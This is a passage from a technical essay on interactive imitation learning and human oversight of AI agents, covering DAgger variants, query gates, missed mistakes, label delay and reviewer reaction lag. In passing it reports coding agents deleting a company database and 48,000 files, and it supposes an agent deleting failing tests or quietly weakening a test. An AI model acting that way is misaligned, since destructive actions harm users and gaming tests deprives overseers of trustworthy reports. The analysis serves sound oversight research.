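The alternative is to improve the expert. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), the teacher practises continuing the student's partial answers, with a reward for reaching the correct result, before it starts teaching. A team could prepare a human reviewer the same way, by having her take over failed runs in a sandbox until she can finish them.

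All of these measurements come from models, mostly on mathematics, so they don't give a value of $\delta$ for a developer reading a coding agent's run. A team would have to measure that itself, using states drawn from the current agent's runs in proportion to how often they occur. It would then investigate each state a second time, more slowly, to find the right answer. If the true value of $\delta$ is near 5%, estimating it to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 states.

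### When the expert and the agent have different information

An expert who is always right can still be a bad teacher if she knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose a developer knows that nobody uses the table `orders_old`, so she labels "delete it" as the next action. The agent doesn't know the table is unused, so it can learn from her label to delete tables with names like that.

An ideal policy with the agent's information would first check whether anything still reads the table. The expert never has a reason to check, so her labels won't include this action no matter how many the agent collects. By the definition used here, she has departed from the ideal policy, even though nothing went wrong in her own run.

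Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, measured the effect of such hidden knowledge. In their simulated clinic, about 100 patients call one after another, and a receptionist has to assign each to one of four physicians or reject them. About a quarter are urgent, and these tend to call late. The penalty is 200 for rejecting an urgent patient, 50 for rejecting a routine one, and less for assigning a patient to a physician they didn't ask for. A good receptionist therefore keeps some places free for urgent patients without knowing how many she will need.

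The experts were optimisation programs. The full-information expert knew every future call and had an average cost of 1,299. The two-stage expert planned for 30 randomly generated futures and had a cost of 1,647. A deterministic expert planned for a single predicted future. Gawas and colleagues trained a small neural network on each expert's labels for 4,000 simulated sessions, either all at once or in 400 rounds of DAgger.

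| Expert that supplied the labels | Agent's cost, trained once | Agent's cost, trained with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 2,137 | 1,957 |
| Deterministic | 1,962 | 1,943 |
| Two-stage, 30 futures | 1,679 | 1,674 |

The expert with the lowest cost produced the worst student. The expert turned away 1.2% of urgent patients, while its student turned away 15% after training once and 11.5% after DAgger. The student couldn't predict which days would be busy, so it could only learn an average of what the expert did on busy and quiet days. The two-stage expert made decisions under the same uncertainty as its student, and the student's cost was within 2% of the expert's.

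DAgger reduced the cost of the student trained on the full-information expert by 8.5%, and the costs of the other students by less than 1%. Gawas and colleagues attribute this difference to the states in the training data. The full-information expert's own plans covered a narrow set of situations, and DAgger had the expert plan again from situations the student had reached. This fixed the narrow coverage, but the student still lacked the expert's information about the future, and it performed much worse than the student of the better-matched expert.

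Ordinary imprecision in the expert mattered much less. The two-stage expert's solver could stop once its plan was provably within a set percentage of the best one. Loosening this limit from 1% to 10% raised the DAgger student's cost from 1,671 to 1,716 and cut the training time from 99 hours to 26. Even the student of the least precise version did far better than the student of the expert with perfect foresight. These results come from one problem with a small network, where urgent calls that arrive late favour experts that plan for uncertainty, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

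The practical advice for a human expert is to label with the action she would take if she knew only what is in the agent's history. This is hard to do consistently because people struggle to ignore what they know. When she can't ignore a fact the agent lacks, she can write it down for the agent, as in the earlier example of the customer's library.

Sometimes the agent has more information than the expert. It may have read a long log file at step 12, while the expert reviewing step 37 sees only a summary. She then gives the same label to situations she could have told apart if she had read the log. Her mistake is systematic, and an agent trained on her labels learns to ignore evidence it had been using.

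### When the agent cannot copy the expert

An expert's odd mistakes can make her policy harder for the agent to represent. Theorists call a guarantee agnostic if, like DAgger's original one, it doesn't assume that some policy in the agent's class matches the expert. When the expert is imperfect, $\delta$ is added to $\epsilon_N$, the disagreement with her that remains even for the best policy in the class.

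A poor fit to the expert can even be an advantage. If her mistakes follow no pattern the agent can represent, the agent may learn the simple rule she usually follows without learning the mistakes. The bound still includes the resulting disagreements as the agent's errors, although the expert was wrong.

Li and Zhang designed an algorithm, MFTPL-P, whose average regret goes to zero for any finite policy class. It trains a group of policies, each on all the labels so far plus some extra states with random labels, and a randomly picked policy from the group chooses each action. The random examples make the group's average behaviour change gradually from round to round, which keeps the regret low. The number of labels needed to reduce the regret part of the bound to a given level grows with $\mu^2T^2$, compared with $T^4$ for behaviour cloning. In the running example, MFTPL-P needs 625 times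 fewer labels by this measure. The algorithm also needs a supply of states covering everywhere its policies might go, which would be difficult to provide for a coding agent.

A simpler version, Bootstrap-DAgger, trains each policy on a random resample of the labels and doesn't need the extra states. A group of five policies trained this way beat ordinary DAgger on most of the simulated robot tasks. The improvement came from the states the group visited. A single policy trained on the group's data did as well as the group, while a group trained on ordinary DAgger's data did no better than DAgger.

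Li and Zhang also note that the misfit $\epsilon_N$ depends on the states that the agent happened to visit during training, so nobody can calculate it beforehand. An earlier bound, which they stated in 2022, avoids this problem by using the worst mixture of states that the agent's policies could produce, but it can be much too pessimistic.

The other limit is that the closest imitator may be a bad choice, as with the narrow road between cliffs that only the expert can drive safely. In Li and Zhang's ski example, one policy in the agent's class takes an easy route at a total cost of 1. The other starts down the expert's fast route but can't keep following the expert, at a total cost of $T-1$, or 49 for a 50-step run. They prove that any no-regret method choosing between these two policies ends up choosing the fast route almost every time, even when the loss measures the cost of each departure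 from the expert.

### When the agent is better than its overseer

Suppose the agent is already better than its overseer. It makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and the overseer, acting in the same states, would make one on 5%. If they never make a mistake in the same state, they disagree on 6% of steps, and the agent is right in five out of six disagreements. DAgger counts every disagreement as the agent's error. Training the agent until it always agrees with the overseer would raise its error rate from 1% to 5%, and the bound on its extra cost from 1 to 5.

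Imitation therefore limits how good the agent can become. The agent can still do better than an expert who makes random mistakes, or better than each member of a group of experts with different strengths, because in both cases the labels already contain the right answers. But it can't learn from labels to take an action that none of the experts would choose.

An improvement in the agent isn't good evidence that the overseer's judgement was sound. Ding and Zhang trained their student only on the answers where the teacher's scores pointed the wrong way, and it improved about as much as with ordinary distillation. They then removed the teacher and lowered the probability of the student's least likely tokens by a fixed amount, which worked about as well. A refined version, which applied a stronger penalty where the student was less certain, reached 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition,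 compared with 35% for distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher.

Ding and Zhang conclude that distillation may work largely by discouraging unlikely tokens. Their experiments cover mathematics, not long runs with tools, where the teacher may contribute more. The teacher was also larger than the student, so they didn't test a weak overseer with a strong agent. Still, their result suggests that if an agent improves under a weaker overseer, some of the gain may be unrelated to the overseer's feedback.

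What an overseer can still contribute depends on the question. A stronger agent may know better than she does how to fix a bug, and running the tests settles a disagreement more fairly than asking her. But her decision partly determines whether it is right for the agent to email a customer or spend money, so her $\delta$ on such questions is close to zero as long as she understands what the action would do. If the agent's work becomes too complicated for her to follow, her $\delta$ rises again, and her approval is only as reliable as the explanation she was given.

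A correction improves the agent, on average, if the overseer is right more often than the agent on that kind of step. An overseer who is right less often than the agent overall can still meet this condition on some steps, such as those that depend on what the customer wants. She would improve the agent more by correcting only those steps than by labelling every state.

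## When the expert sees only some of the steps

An overseer who corrects only some of an agent's steps needs a way to choose them. Researchers call the rule that brings in the expert a gate. A person can act as the gate by watching and stepping in, or a program can estimate when the agent needs help. DAgger uses a weighted coin toss to decide whose action to execute, but the expert labels every state either way. Later methods usually collect labels only when the gate brings in the expert. This saves much of her time, but it changes what one can prove about the agent from the labels.

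### A person decides when to take over

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that the coin toss makes people worse teachers. If the expert's actions never take effect, she can't see what her corrections would do. If they take effect at random moments, the car seems to respond late to the steering wheel, and people tend to overcorrect when that happens.

In human-gated DAgger, the expert watches the agent drive a car and takes over when she judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. She returns control once the car is safe. The dataset starts with ordinary demonstrations, and only her actions during these recoveries are added to it. After each round, the agent retrains on all the data collected so far.

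Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Each method started from 10,000 demonstrated steps and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated agent learned faster and more steadily than agents trained with DAgger or with more demonstrations. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds, when the coin toss gave the agent control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made the driver's labels worse.

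A further test used a real car with simulated obstacles. The behaviour-cloning agent had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger agent had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated agent had no collisions and never left the road. The test covered only five obstacle layouts, so these results are little more than a reason for further testing.

The takeovers also helped to show where the agent was likely to fail. The agent was an ensemble of neural networks, and its "doubt" was high in states where their outputs differed. Kelly and colleagues set a safety threshold by averaging the doubt at the last quarter of the takeovers. When they started the trained agent in simulated states below the threshold, it collided about once every 1,650 metres, compared with once every 130 metres when it started above. Doubt is therefore a useful warning sign, though the agent still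 crashed after starting in some states below the threshold.

### The agent decides when to ask

A human gate reduces the number of labels the expert has to give, but the expert still has to watch every step. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot request help instead, so its supervisor can do other work between requests. The robot requests help when a state fails either of two tests.

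The first test is for novelty and, like the doubt measure, uses how much the actions proposed by an ensemble vary. The second is for risk in states that are familiar but demanding, such as threading a ring over a peg. Similarly, a coding agent might have seen hundreds of database migrations and still be likely to get the next one wrong. A separate network, $\hat Q$, estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task by itself, discounted for taking longer. The risk of action $a$ in state $s$ is $1-\hat Q(s,a)$.

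The supervisor sets the thresholds indirectly by choosing a budget $\alpha$, the share of steps at which she is willing to take a request. The program then sets each threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the scores from all the states the robot has visited lies above it. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the robot asks for help when a state is more novel or riskier than 99% of past states. Requests can exceed the budget because there are two tests. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a takeover on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

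Once the supervisor takes control, she keeps it until the robot's proposed action is close to hers and its risk is below the median for past states. This risk limit is much stricter than the one for requesting help, which makes takeovers longer but less frequent.

In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Hoque and colleagues trained one agent with each of several gates, then tested each agent both alone and with its gate and a supervisor.

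| Gate | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with gate and supervisor, out of 20 | Human actions per successful gated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger: predicted disagreement with the expert | 24 | 17 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger: the same, with longer takeovers | 48 | 11 | 12.6 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 57 | 20 | 17.1 |
| Risk test only | 49 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Novelty test only | 49 | 18 | 9.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger: both tests | 73 | 20 | 21.3 |

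Using both tests worked much better than using either one alone. The ThriftyDAgger agent also performed better on its own than the agent trained by a watching human, but it had received about 44 human actions per training run, against 20 for the other agent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that its requests were better timed.

In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between requests, they played a card-matching memory game, which stood in for other work. With the human gate, they watched all three robots continuously instead of playing the game. Each session lasted 350 time steps.

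| Gate | Tasks completed by the three robots | Takeovers | Human actions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | No game |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. People also reported less frustration and mental load than with SafeDAgger or the human gate. The study had only ten participants, and they still spent about half of each session controlling a robot. But it shows that a person who watches everything can get less done than one who responds to well-chosen requests.

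### Other signals for asking

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduced the earlier gate in these comparisons. A classifier predicts whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set amount. After the supervisor takes over, the program can compare the two actions directly, and it returns control to the robot only when the difference has fallen below a lower threshold. The weakness of this signal is that a large difference may be harmless, as when a gripper moves through empty space, while a small one can ruin a grasp.

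In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) propose RND-DAgger, a gate that ignores actions and checks only whether the state is unfamiliar. A network with fixed random weights turns each state into a set of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers on the training states, so its error is small for familiar states and large for unfamiliar ones. After a takeover, the expert keeps control until the states have looked familiar for a minimum number of steps in a row. Because the gate ignores actions, it is unaffected when an expert varies between equally good ones, which can mislead a disagreement gate.

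In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the robot shows its planned action when it is uncertain. The teacher can approve the plan, which turns it into a training example with little effort, or demonstrate a better one. She can also relabel a wrong plan as the right answer to a different instruction. If the robot plans to pick up the red block when told to pick up the blue one, the plan becomes an example of picking up the red one.

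*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a network to score how likely the expert is to object to the agent's current action. The gate, AIM, learns to give high scores to agent actions that differ from the expert's and low scores to the expert's own. Training also passes the scores back to earlier steps, so the agent can ask for help before it reaches the point of disagreement. As the agent's actions approach the expert's, the scores fall and the agent asks less often.

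| Gate | What it measures | Expert effort and performance |
|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger | Predicted disagreement | Matched DAgger on three simulated movement tasks with 88% fewer expert actions |
| RND-DAgger | Unfamiliar states | 94% success in a racing game with 368 handovers, against 95% with 18,391 for an ensemble gate |
| ASkDAgger | Uncertainty about the planned action | Equalled or beat ThriftyDAgger on simulated packing tasks with fewer demonstrations from the teacher |
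| AIM | Predicted objection to the current action | 82% success in a driving simulator after about 2,000 expert steps, against 58% for ThriftyDAgger |

These savings are large, but a program or a trained network played the expert in the LazyDAgger, RND-DAgger and AIM comparisons. The AIM test also favoured its gate, because the simulated expert intervened whenever its action and the agent's differed by more than a set amount, which is what the gate learns to predict. People don't follow such a simple rule. Biré and colleagues also ran a racing test with a human expert. Their gate produced about the same performance as the human gate from a similar number of demonstrations, and the expert spent less time watching.

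All these agents were robots, simulated vehicles or game characters. Novelty is harder to define for a coding agent because its state includes its whole history, so almost every state is new. The gate would need a measure of which histories are relevantly similar.

### What a gate does to the guarantee

DAgger's guarantee for the agent requires that the expert label every state in the agent's runs and that the expert's share of control fade to zero. With a gate, the expert labels only selected states and may keep taking over indefinitely, so the states in the data depend on both the agent and the gate.

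The proof still works for the agent, gate and expert as a combined system, which we can call $\pi_g$. As in the proof of DAgger's bound, replace the expert with the new policy one step at a time. At steps where the gate gives the expert control, the swap changes nothing. At the other steps, it adds at most the recovery cost $\mu$, and only if the agent departs from what she would do. Therefore

$$J(\pi_g) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T \epsilon_{\text{miss}},$$

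where $\epsilon_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of the system's steps on which the agent is in control and departs from the expert. Suppose the agent would depart on 1% of steps and the gate catches four-fifths of these departures in time. Then $\epsilon_{\text{miss}}$ is 0.2%, and the bound in the running example falls from 1 to 0.2.

This doesn't tell us how well the agent would do without the gate. DAgger's $2T\beta$ lemma limits how far random help from the expert can shift the visited states. If she has a 2% chance of taking over at each step of a 50-step run, that limit is 2, which is the largest possible shift, so the lemma is uninformative. Its exact form gives 1.27, because about 36% of runs would have no takeover, but that is still a weak limit.

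Real gates don't trigger at random, and a takeover usually lasts several steps, but a similar argument applies. Until the first takeover, a gated run is the same as the run the agent would have produced alone, so the success rates with and without the gate can differ by at most the share of runs that contain a takeover.

In the ring task, the ThriftyDAgger supervisor took over 1.35 times in the average successful run and supplied about a fifth of the actions, so that limit allows a very large drop in success when the supervisor leaves. In practice, the ThriftyDAgger agent succeeded in 20 of 20 runs with the supervisor and 73 of 100 without. The human-gated agent went from 20 of 20 to 57 of 100.

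The perfect scores are for the agent, the gate and the supervisor together, so they no longer apply if someone removes the gate. They may also no longer apply after smaller changes. If a team raises the threshold to reduce interruptions, or retrains the agent but keeps the old threshold, it has a new system that reaches different states and misses different mistakes.

With some gates, the expert takes over less often as the agent improves. Kelly and colleagues' driver supplied fewer labels in the last round because the agent had learned to avoid unsafe states without help. As takeovers become rare, the gated runs become more like the agent's own. ThriftyDAgger's budget prevents this, since some states always rank among the riskiest 1%. As Luijkx and colleagues point out, its query rate doesn't depend on how good the agent is. A steady rate of review may be welcome when an agent is deployed,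 but it means the data never come to represent the agent acting alone.

To find out how the agent performs without the expert, a developer has to let it work alone, preferably in a sandbox. The gate can log where it would have called the expert, without handing over control, and the expert can label the runs afterwards.

### Mistakes the gate misses

The bound for the combined system depends on $\epsilon_{\text{miss}}$, which can't be determined from the gate's own labels. When the gate leaves the agent in control, nobody records what the expert would have done, so a mistake looks the same in the data as a correct action.

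Suppose the coding agent does 1,000 runs of 50 steps and makes 500 mistakes, an error rate of 1%. The gate sends 1,000 of the 50,000 steps to the developer to label, including 300 of the mistakes. If the team counts only the labeled mistakes, it gets an error rate of 0.6% across all 50,000 steps. With a worse gate that finds only 50 mistakes, the measured rate would be 0.1%, and the same agent would look six times better.

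The same gap affects training. The agent gets corrections for 300 mistakes but not for the other 200, which it may keep making. No-regret learning can reduce the loss on labelled states while the loss on unlabelled states stays high. Even a mistake that someone notices may go unlabelled. If a developer takes over at step 14 because of a bad edit at step 10, her actions show the agent how to recover, but not what it should have done at step 10.

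In one case from Cai and colleagues' driving simulator, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert intervened, but the ensemble's networks predicted similar actions, so an uncertainty gate would not have requested help. On a curve that the agent could handle, the networks' predictions differed, so the gate would have requested unnecessary help. In states that called for hard braking or a sharp turn, agents trained with uncertainty gates departed from the expert more often than the agent trained with AIM. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Likewise, a language model sampled five times can propose the same wrong command each time.

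Randomly checking the steps the gate leaves unlabeled corrects the estimated error rate. In the example, there are 49,000 such steps, and 200 of them are mistakes. If the developer labels a random 2% of them, or 980, she should find about four mistakes. Each checked step represents 50, so finding four gives an estimate of 200 missed mistakes and 500 in total, which is correct. Because the sample contains so few mistakes, the standard error is about 100 mistakes, or 0.2 percentage points on an estimated error rate of 1%. The checks require about as many labels as the gate does.

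The selection has to be random, with a known probability for each step. The check should also add a label without taking control, so it doesn't alter the run. If the team gives each checked label 50 times the usual weight in training, the average loss is right for all the states the combined system visits, but it still isn't the loss for the agent alone.

Ruling out rare mistakes takes far more checks. If 980 checks find nothing wrong, the mistake rate among unlabelled steps could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 150 missed mistakes. Showing with 95% confidence that a harmful action happens less than once in 1,000 runs, or once in 50,000 steps, would take about 150,000 checks that all find nothing.

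ASkDAgger builds random checks into the gate. The user chooses a sensitivity, which is the share of the robot's wrong plans that should reach the teacher. The robot asks whenever its uncertainty is above a threshold, and also on a random share $p$ of steps. If the threshold alone catches a share $\sigma_\gamma$ of the wrong plans, the overall sensitivity is

$$\sigma = \sigma_\gamma + p\,(1-\sigma_\gamma).$$

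In the simulated packing tasks, the target was 90% and $p$ was 20%, so the threshold had to catch 87.5% by itself.

To choose that threshold, the program has to estimate how many wrong plans it is missing. It uses the teacher's recent answers to fit a curve for the chance of failure at each level of uncertainty, then fills in likely outcomes for the steps where the robot didn't ask. Without the random queries, all the answers would come from steps with high uncertainty, and the curve at lower uncertainty would be guesswork. Luijkx and colleagues tested nine sensitivity targets from 10% to 90% on a digit-recognition task, repeating each ten times, and the actual sensitivity stayed close to the target.

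The curve assumes that the chance of failure changes steadily with uncertainty. That could be wrong if, for example, an outdated instruction makes a coding agent confidently use the wrong command in one repository. The random queries would eventually include such cases, but the curve might still underestimate how common they are.

### What silence means

When a person acts as the gate, a step without a takeover is ambiguous. She may have agreed with the action, disagreed but thought it harmless, failed to notice a mistake, or not been looking.

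Suppose the agent is wrong on 1% of steps. If the watcher stops 80% of its mistakes and never interrupts a correct action, an action she lets through has about a 0.2% chance of being wrong. If she stops only 20% of mistakes, the chance is about 0.8%, and if she isn't watching, it is 1%. In all three cases, the log shows no intervention for that action. A team can't tell how strongly this suggests the action was correct until it has measured the share of mistakes she stops, for instance by having someone carefully review a random sample of the steps she let pass.

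Human-gated DAgger leaves the agent's own actions out of the training data, even when the expert doesn't intervene. This is sensible because the expert is judging whether the car is safe, and she may let it follow a path she wouldn't have chosen. If those actions counted as correct labels, the agent would train on its own habits, which hurt the larger agent in the bug-fixing experiment by Lauffer and colleagues.

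Kelly and colleagues also warn that their method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise danger and react to it. A car drifting out of its lane is obvious. But if a coding agent weakens one test in a change that covers twenty files, a developer who skims the output will probably miss it, so her silence is poor evidence that the change is sound.

When an automatic gate decides whether to consult the expert, the lack of a correction may only mean that she wasn't asked. ASkDAgger distinguishes this from approval by recording 1 when the teacher approves the robot's plan, −1 when she rejects it and demonstrates another, and 0 when the robot didn't ask her. Developers could record the same distinction in a coding agent's logs, so that later training and error estimates don't treat unreviewed actions as approved.

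### A query rule with proven limits

The gates above get their thresholds from a budget, a target or trial and error. Sekhari and colleagues derive a query rule with proven limits on both the agent's shortfall and the number of queries. The agent keeps control throughout. It acts and then decides whether to ask what the expert would have done, so asking doesn't change the rest of the run.

The rule is easiest to see with two actions. Let $f^*(s)$ be a number between −1 and 1 whose sign shows which action the expert prefers in state $s$ and whose size is her margin, the gap between her probabilities for the two actions. The agent has an estimate $\hat f(s)$. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the largest difference, in that state, between the estimate and any model that still fits the labels so far. The agent asks when

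$$|\hat f(s)| \le \Delta(s).$$

Suppose the estimate is 0.6, which means the expert would choose the first action 80% of the time. If $\Delta$ is 0.3, the true value lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Every model that fits the labels then gives the first action a higher probability, so the agent doesn't ask the expert. If $\Delta$ is 0.7, the true value could be as low as −0.1, so the agent asks.

With high probability, the expert's true model is among those that still fit. In that case, the agent takes her preferred action at every step where it doesn't ask. If the assumptions hold, random checks aren't needed to find missed mistakes, because there are none.

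Regret here is the total reward that the expert's preferred actions would have earned over all the runs, minus what the agent earned. Let $m_\epsilon$ be the number of steps, over all those runs, at which her preferred actions would have led to a state where her margin is $\epsilon$ or less. For a finite class of $|\mathcal F|$ models at each step, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

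$$\text{regret} \lesssim T m_\epsilon + \frac{T^2 \ln|\mathcal F|}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{queries} \lesssim T m_\epsilon + \frac{T^2\, D\, \ln|\mathcal F|}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The extra factor $D$ is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of states in which, for each state, some model in the class nearly matches the truth on all the earlier states but is clearly wrong on that one. For a linear model, $D$ is roughly the number of parameters. In the worst case, it is almost as large as the number of models in the class.

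With 50-step runs, a million models per step, and an expert whose margin is always above 0.5 on her preferred path, the regret bound is about 138,000 in total, however many runs there are. Over 138,000 runs, this averages to a shortfall of 1 per run. With $D = 10$, the query bound is about 1.4 million, or 20% of the steps in those runs, and this share keeps falling as the agent does more runs. These are worst-case figures, and a practical version might need far fewer queries. In a pole-balancing experiment with neural networks, the method matched agents that had asked the expert at every step, while making significantly fewer queries.

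No query rule can avoid a factor like $D$. Sekhari and colleagues prove this for a simpler problem, in which the agent's actions don't affect later states. There is a class of 1,000 models for which any method that makes fewer than 1,000 queries can have a regret of at least 1,000 over a million rounds, even though the expert always has a clear preference. The difficulty comes from models that differ from the truth in only one kind of state. A label for one such state gives the agent no information about the others, just as the build commands for one unusual repository don't help it build another.

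They also consider an expert who only reveals whether the agent's action matches hers, which is close to approving or rejecting it. In the same simpler problem, the worst-case regret bound grows with the square root of the number of possible actions. The bound is ten times higher with 200 possible commands than with two, and it is useless for a language model that can write any command.

The main bounds depend on these assumptions:

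- A known class of models contains the expert's true preferences at every step.
- Each label is a random draw from those preferences, so the agent's standard is whatever the expert usually prefers, right or wrong.
- Her preferences are clear on most of the path that her preferred actions lead to.
- The agent has a no-regret method for predicting her labels and can work out $\Delta(s)$, which means searching all the models that still fit.
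- She answers every query.

The environment can change between runs, even in the worst possible way. The first and fourth assumptions are the hardest to meet with a language model. A person's preferences may not match any model in the agent's class, and nobody can search every setting of a large network's parameters. If the true model isn't in the class, the agent can be sure of the wrong action and never ask the expert, so random checks are still useful.

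The rule also differs from the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, in which the agent asks before it takes an unfamiliar action. Under this rule, the agent acts first, even when unsure. The regret bound limits the total loss from the resulting mistakes but doesn't prevent any individual mistake, so the method is better suited to training in a sandbox than to live work.

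## When the expert is slower than the agent

So far, we have assumed that the expert answers as soon as the agent needs her. In practice, a developer may take a day to label a run, or a minute to react while the agent keeps working. Label delay, the time between a run and the arrival of its labels, slows training. Reaction lag, the time between a mistake and the expert's intervention, gives the agent time to do more damage.

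### Late labels slow the learning

DAgger's guarantee needs the agent's average regret to go to zero. This can still happen when feedback is late, as Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, show. Suppose a learner with immediate feedback has a total regret of at most $R(N)$ after $N$ rounds. If the feedback from every round arrives $d$ rounds late, the total can be kept to

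$$(d+1)\,R\!\left(\frac{N}{d+1}\right).$$

The method, which goes back to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), is to train $d+1$ separate copies of the learner and use them in turn. If $d = 2$, the first copy acts in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on. The feedback from round 1 arrives before round 4, so that copy never acts without it. But each copy learns from only a third of the rounds. In the worst case no method does better, because an opponent could change the problem every three rounds, just as the feedback on the old problem comes in.

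Dividing the formula by $N$ shows that the average regret after $N$ rounds with the delay is the same as after $N/(d+1)$ rounds without it. In the running example, regret added 2.8 to the bound on extra cost after 100 rounds and 0.4 after 1,000. If labels arrive nine rounds late, regret adds 2.8 after 1,000 rounds and 0.4 after 10,000.

Retraining changes the distribution of states between DAgger's rounds, so only the bound in which delay multiplies the regret is safe. If every round drew its states from the same distribution, a delay would only add a fixed amount to the total regret. Joulani and colleagues also assume that the delay doesn't depend on what the learner did. That assumption could fail if developers take longest over the agent's messiest runs.

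Training ten copies of a language model, each on a tenth of the labels, would be wasteful. Later methods keep one learner and update it whenever feedback arrives. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound of roughly $\sqrt{N+D}$ for convex losses, where $D$ is the sum of the delays over all $N$ rounds. If every label is $d$ rounds late, $D$ is about $Nd$, and learning is again about $d+1$ times slower.

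A few very late labels do little harm. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) gives a regret bound in which each round the learner skips adds 1, while the delays of the rounds it keeps are summed under a square root. Suppose the labels for five early rounds out of 1,000 each arrive 500 rounds late and the rest arrive on time. Ignoring constants, the delays add $\sqrt{2{,}500} = 50$ to the bound if the learner keeps those five rounds, and 5 if it skips them.

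A backlog that keeps growing is much worse. If the agent finishes two batches of runs for every batch the developer labels, $D$ grows with $N^2$. The bound then grows in proportion to $N$, so it no longer guarantees that the average goes to zero. She would do better to label a random half of the runs promptly. Every run is equally likely to be chosen, so the labels still represent the states the agent visits.

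Labelling whole runs creates a delay even if the expert never takes a break. In a 50-step run, the agent can't learn from the label for step 1 until the expert has labelled the other 49 steps. Li and Zhang point out that this kind of delay multiplies the number of labels needed by the horizon, which is 50 here. STAGGER avoids the delay by collecting one label at a time.

### Stale labels

By the time a batch of labels arrives, the developer may have retrained the agent several times on earlier batches. Suppose the labels for version 7 arrive when version 10 is running. Version 7 often opened the wrong file, but version 10 rarely does, so a label that shows how to close the file is less useful than it was. Version 10 may also have started deleting failing tests, and no label about that will arrive until version 13 is running.

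Labels that arrive late are still correct measurements of version 7's error rate on its own states, so the guarantee still holds for the average over all versions. But a developer who calculates an error rate from the newest labels is measuring the agent as it was three versions ago. That rate is a poor guide to version 10, because nobody has labelled the states that version 10 reaches.

How much this matters depends on how fast the agent is changing. Ryabchenko and colleagues split regret into the part a learner would have without delay and a drift term, which measures how far its choices move while feedback is outstanding. Smaller updates reduce the drift, but the learner then learns less from the labels it already has. Their analysis assumes that the losses are fixed in advance, whereas DAgger's losses depend on the agent, so the split is only a guide for DAgger.

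When Qiu and colleagues' algorithm combines several learners, feedback can become stale because the weights on those learners may change before it arrives. Applying the update to the current weights breaks the usual proof, so the algorithm sets aside part of the old weights and updates those instead. A team training a language model could at least record which version produced each run, so it knows which agent its labels describe.

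A late label can also be wrong by the time the agent trains on it, if the team's rules have changed since the expert gave it.

### When the correction comes too late

Suppose the coding agent takes a step every 3 seconds, and a reviewer needs 60 seconds to notice a mistake, understand it and step in. The agent takes 20 more steps in that time. Assume that she notices every mistake and that each extra step adds at most 1 to the total cost. A mistake that would have cost 2 with an immediate takeover now costs up to 22. The agent makes half a mistake per run on average, so the bound on expected extra cost rises from 1 to 11. For a lag of $k$ steps, it is

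$$J(\pi_g) \le J(\pi^*) + (\mu + k)\,T\epsilon,$$

where $\pi_g$ is the agent and the reviewer working together.

The assumption about extra steps is a little generous. If each of the 20 steps were a new mistake that also added 2 to the total, the total for one mistake could reach 42 and the bound would be 21. But a mistake near the end of the run leaves fewer steps to waste. With mistakes spread evenly over the run, the original assumption gives a bound of about 9.

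| Time per agent step | Reviewer's reaction time | Lag in steps | Most that one mistake can cost | Bound on extra cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 3 seconds | 60 seconds | 20 | 22 | 11 |
| 1 second | 60 seconds | 60 | 50 | 25 |

In the last row, the run ends before the reviewer can act, and the bound is the original behaviour cloning bound. Speeding up an agent can therefore make its reviewer useless, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

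More rounds of training make up for a label delay, but they don't shorten a reaction lag. After 10,000 rounds, the agent still takes 20 steps before the reviewer intervenes, so training helps with the lag only by making mistakes rarer.

Stepping in after an irreversible action does not help. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion at PocketOS took 9 seconds, which is three steps at the pace of the running example. A reviewer with a 60-second lag would still have been reading. Damage can also build up quickly over many small actions. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, more than half would have gone before that reviewer could stop it. The long-run guarantee for training can still hold after such an accident, because the reviewer's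 late label is useful for training later versions.

### Taking control and giving it back

Reaction lag can also make the expert's corrections worse. Kelly and colleagues suspected that apparent lag in the steering had spoiled their drivers' labels. They compare the problem to one in aviation, where a pilot who tries to steady an aircraft can overcorrect and make it swing further. The researchers didn't measure label quality separately, so lag is only a plausible explanation for their results.

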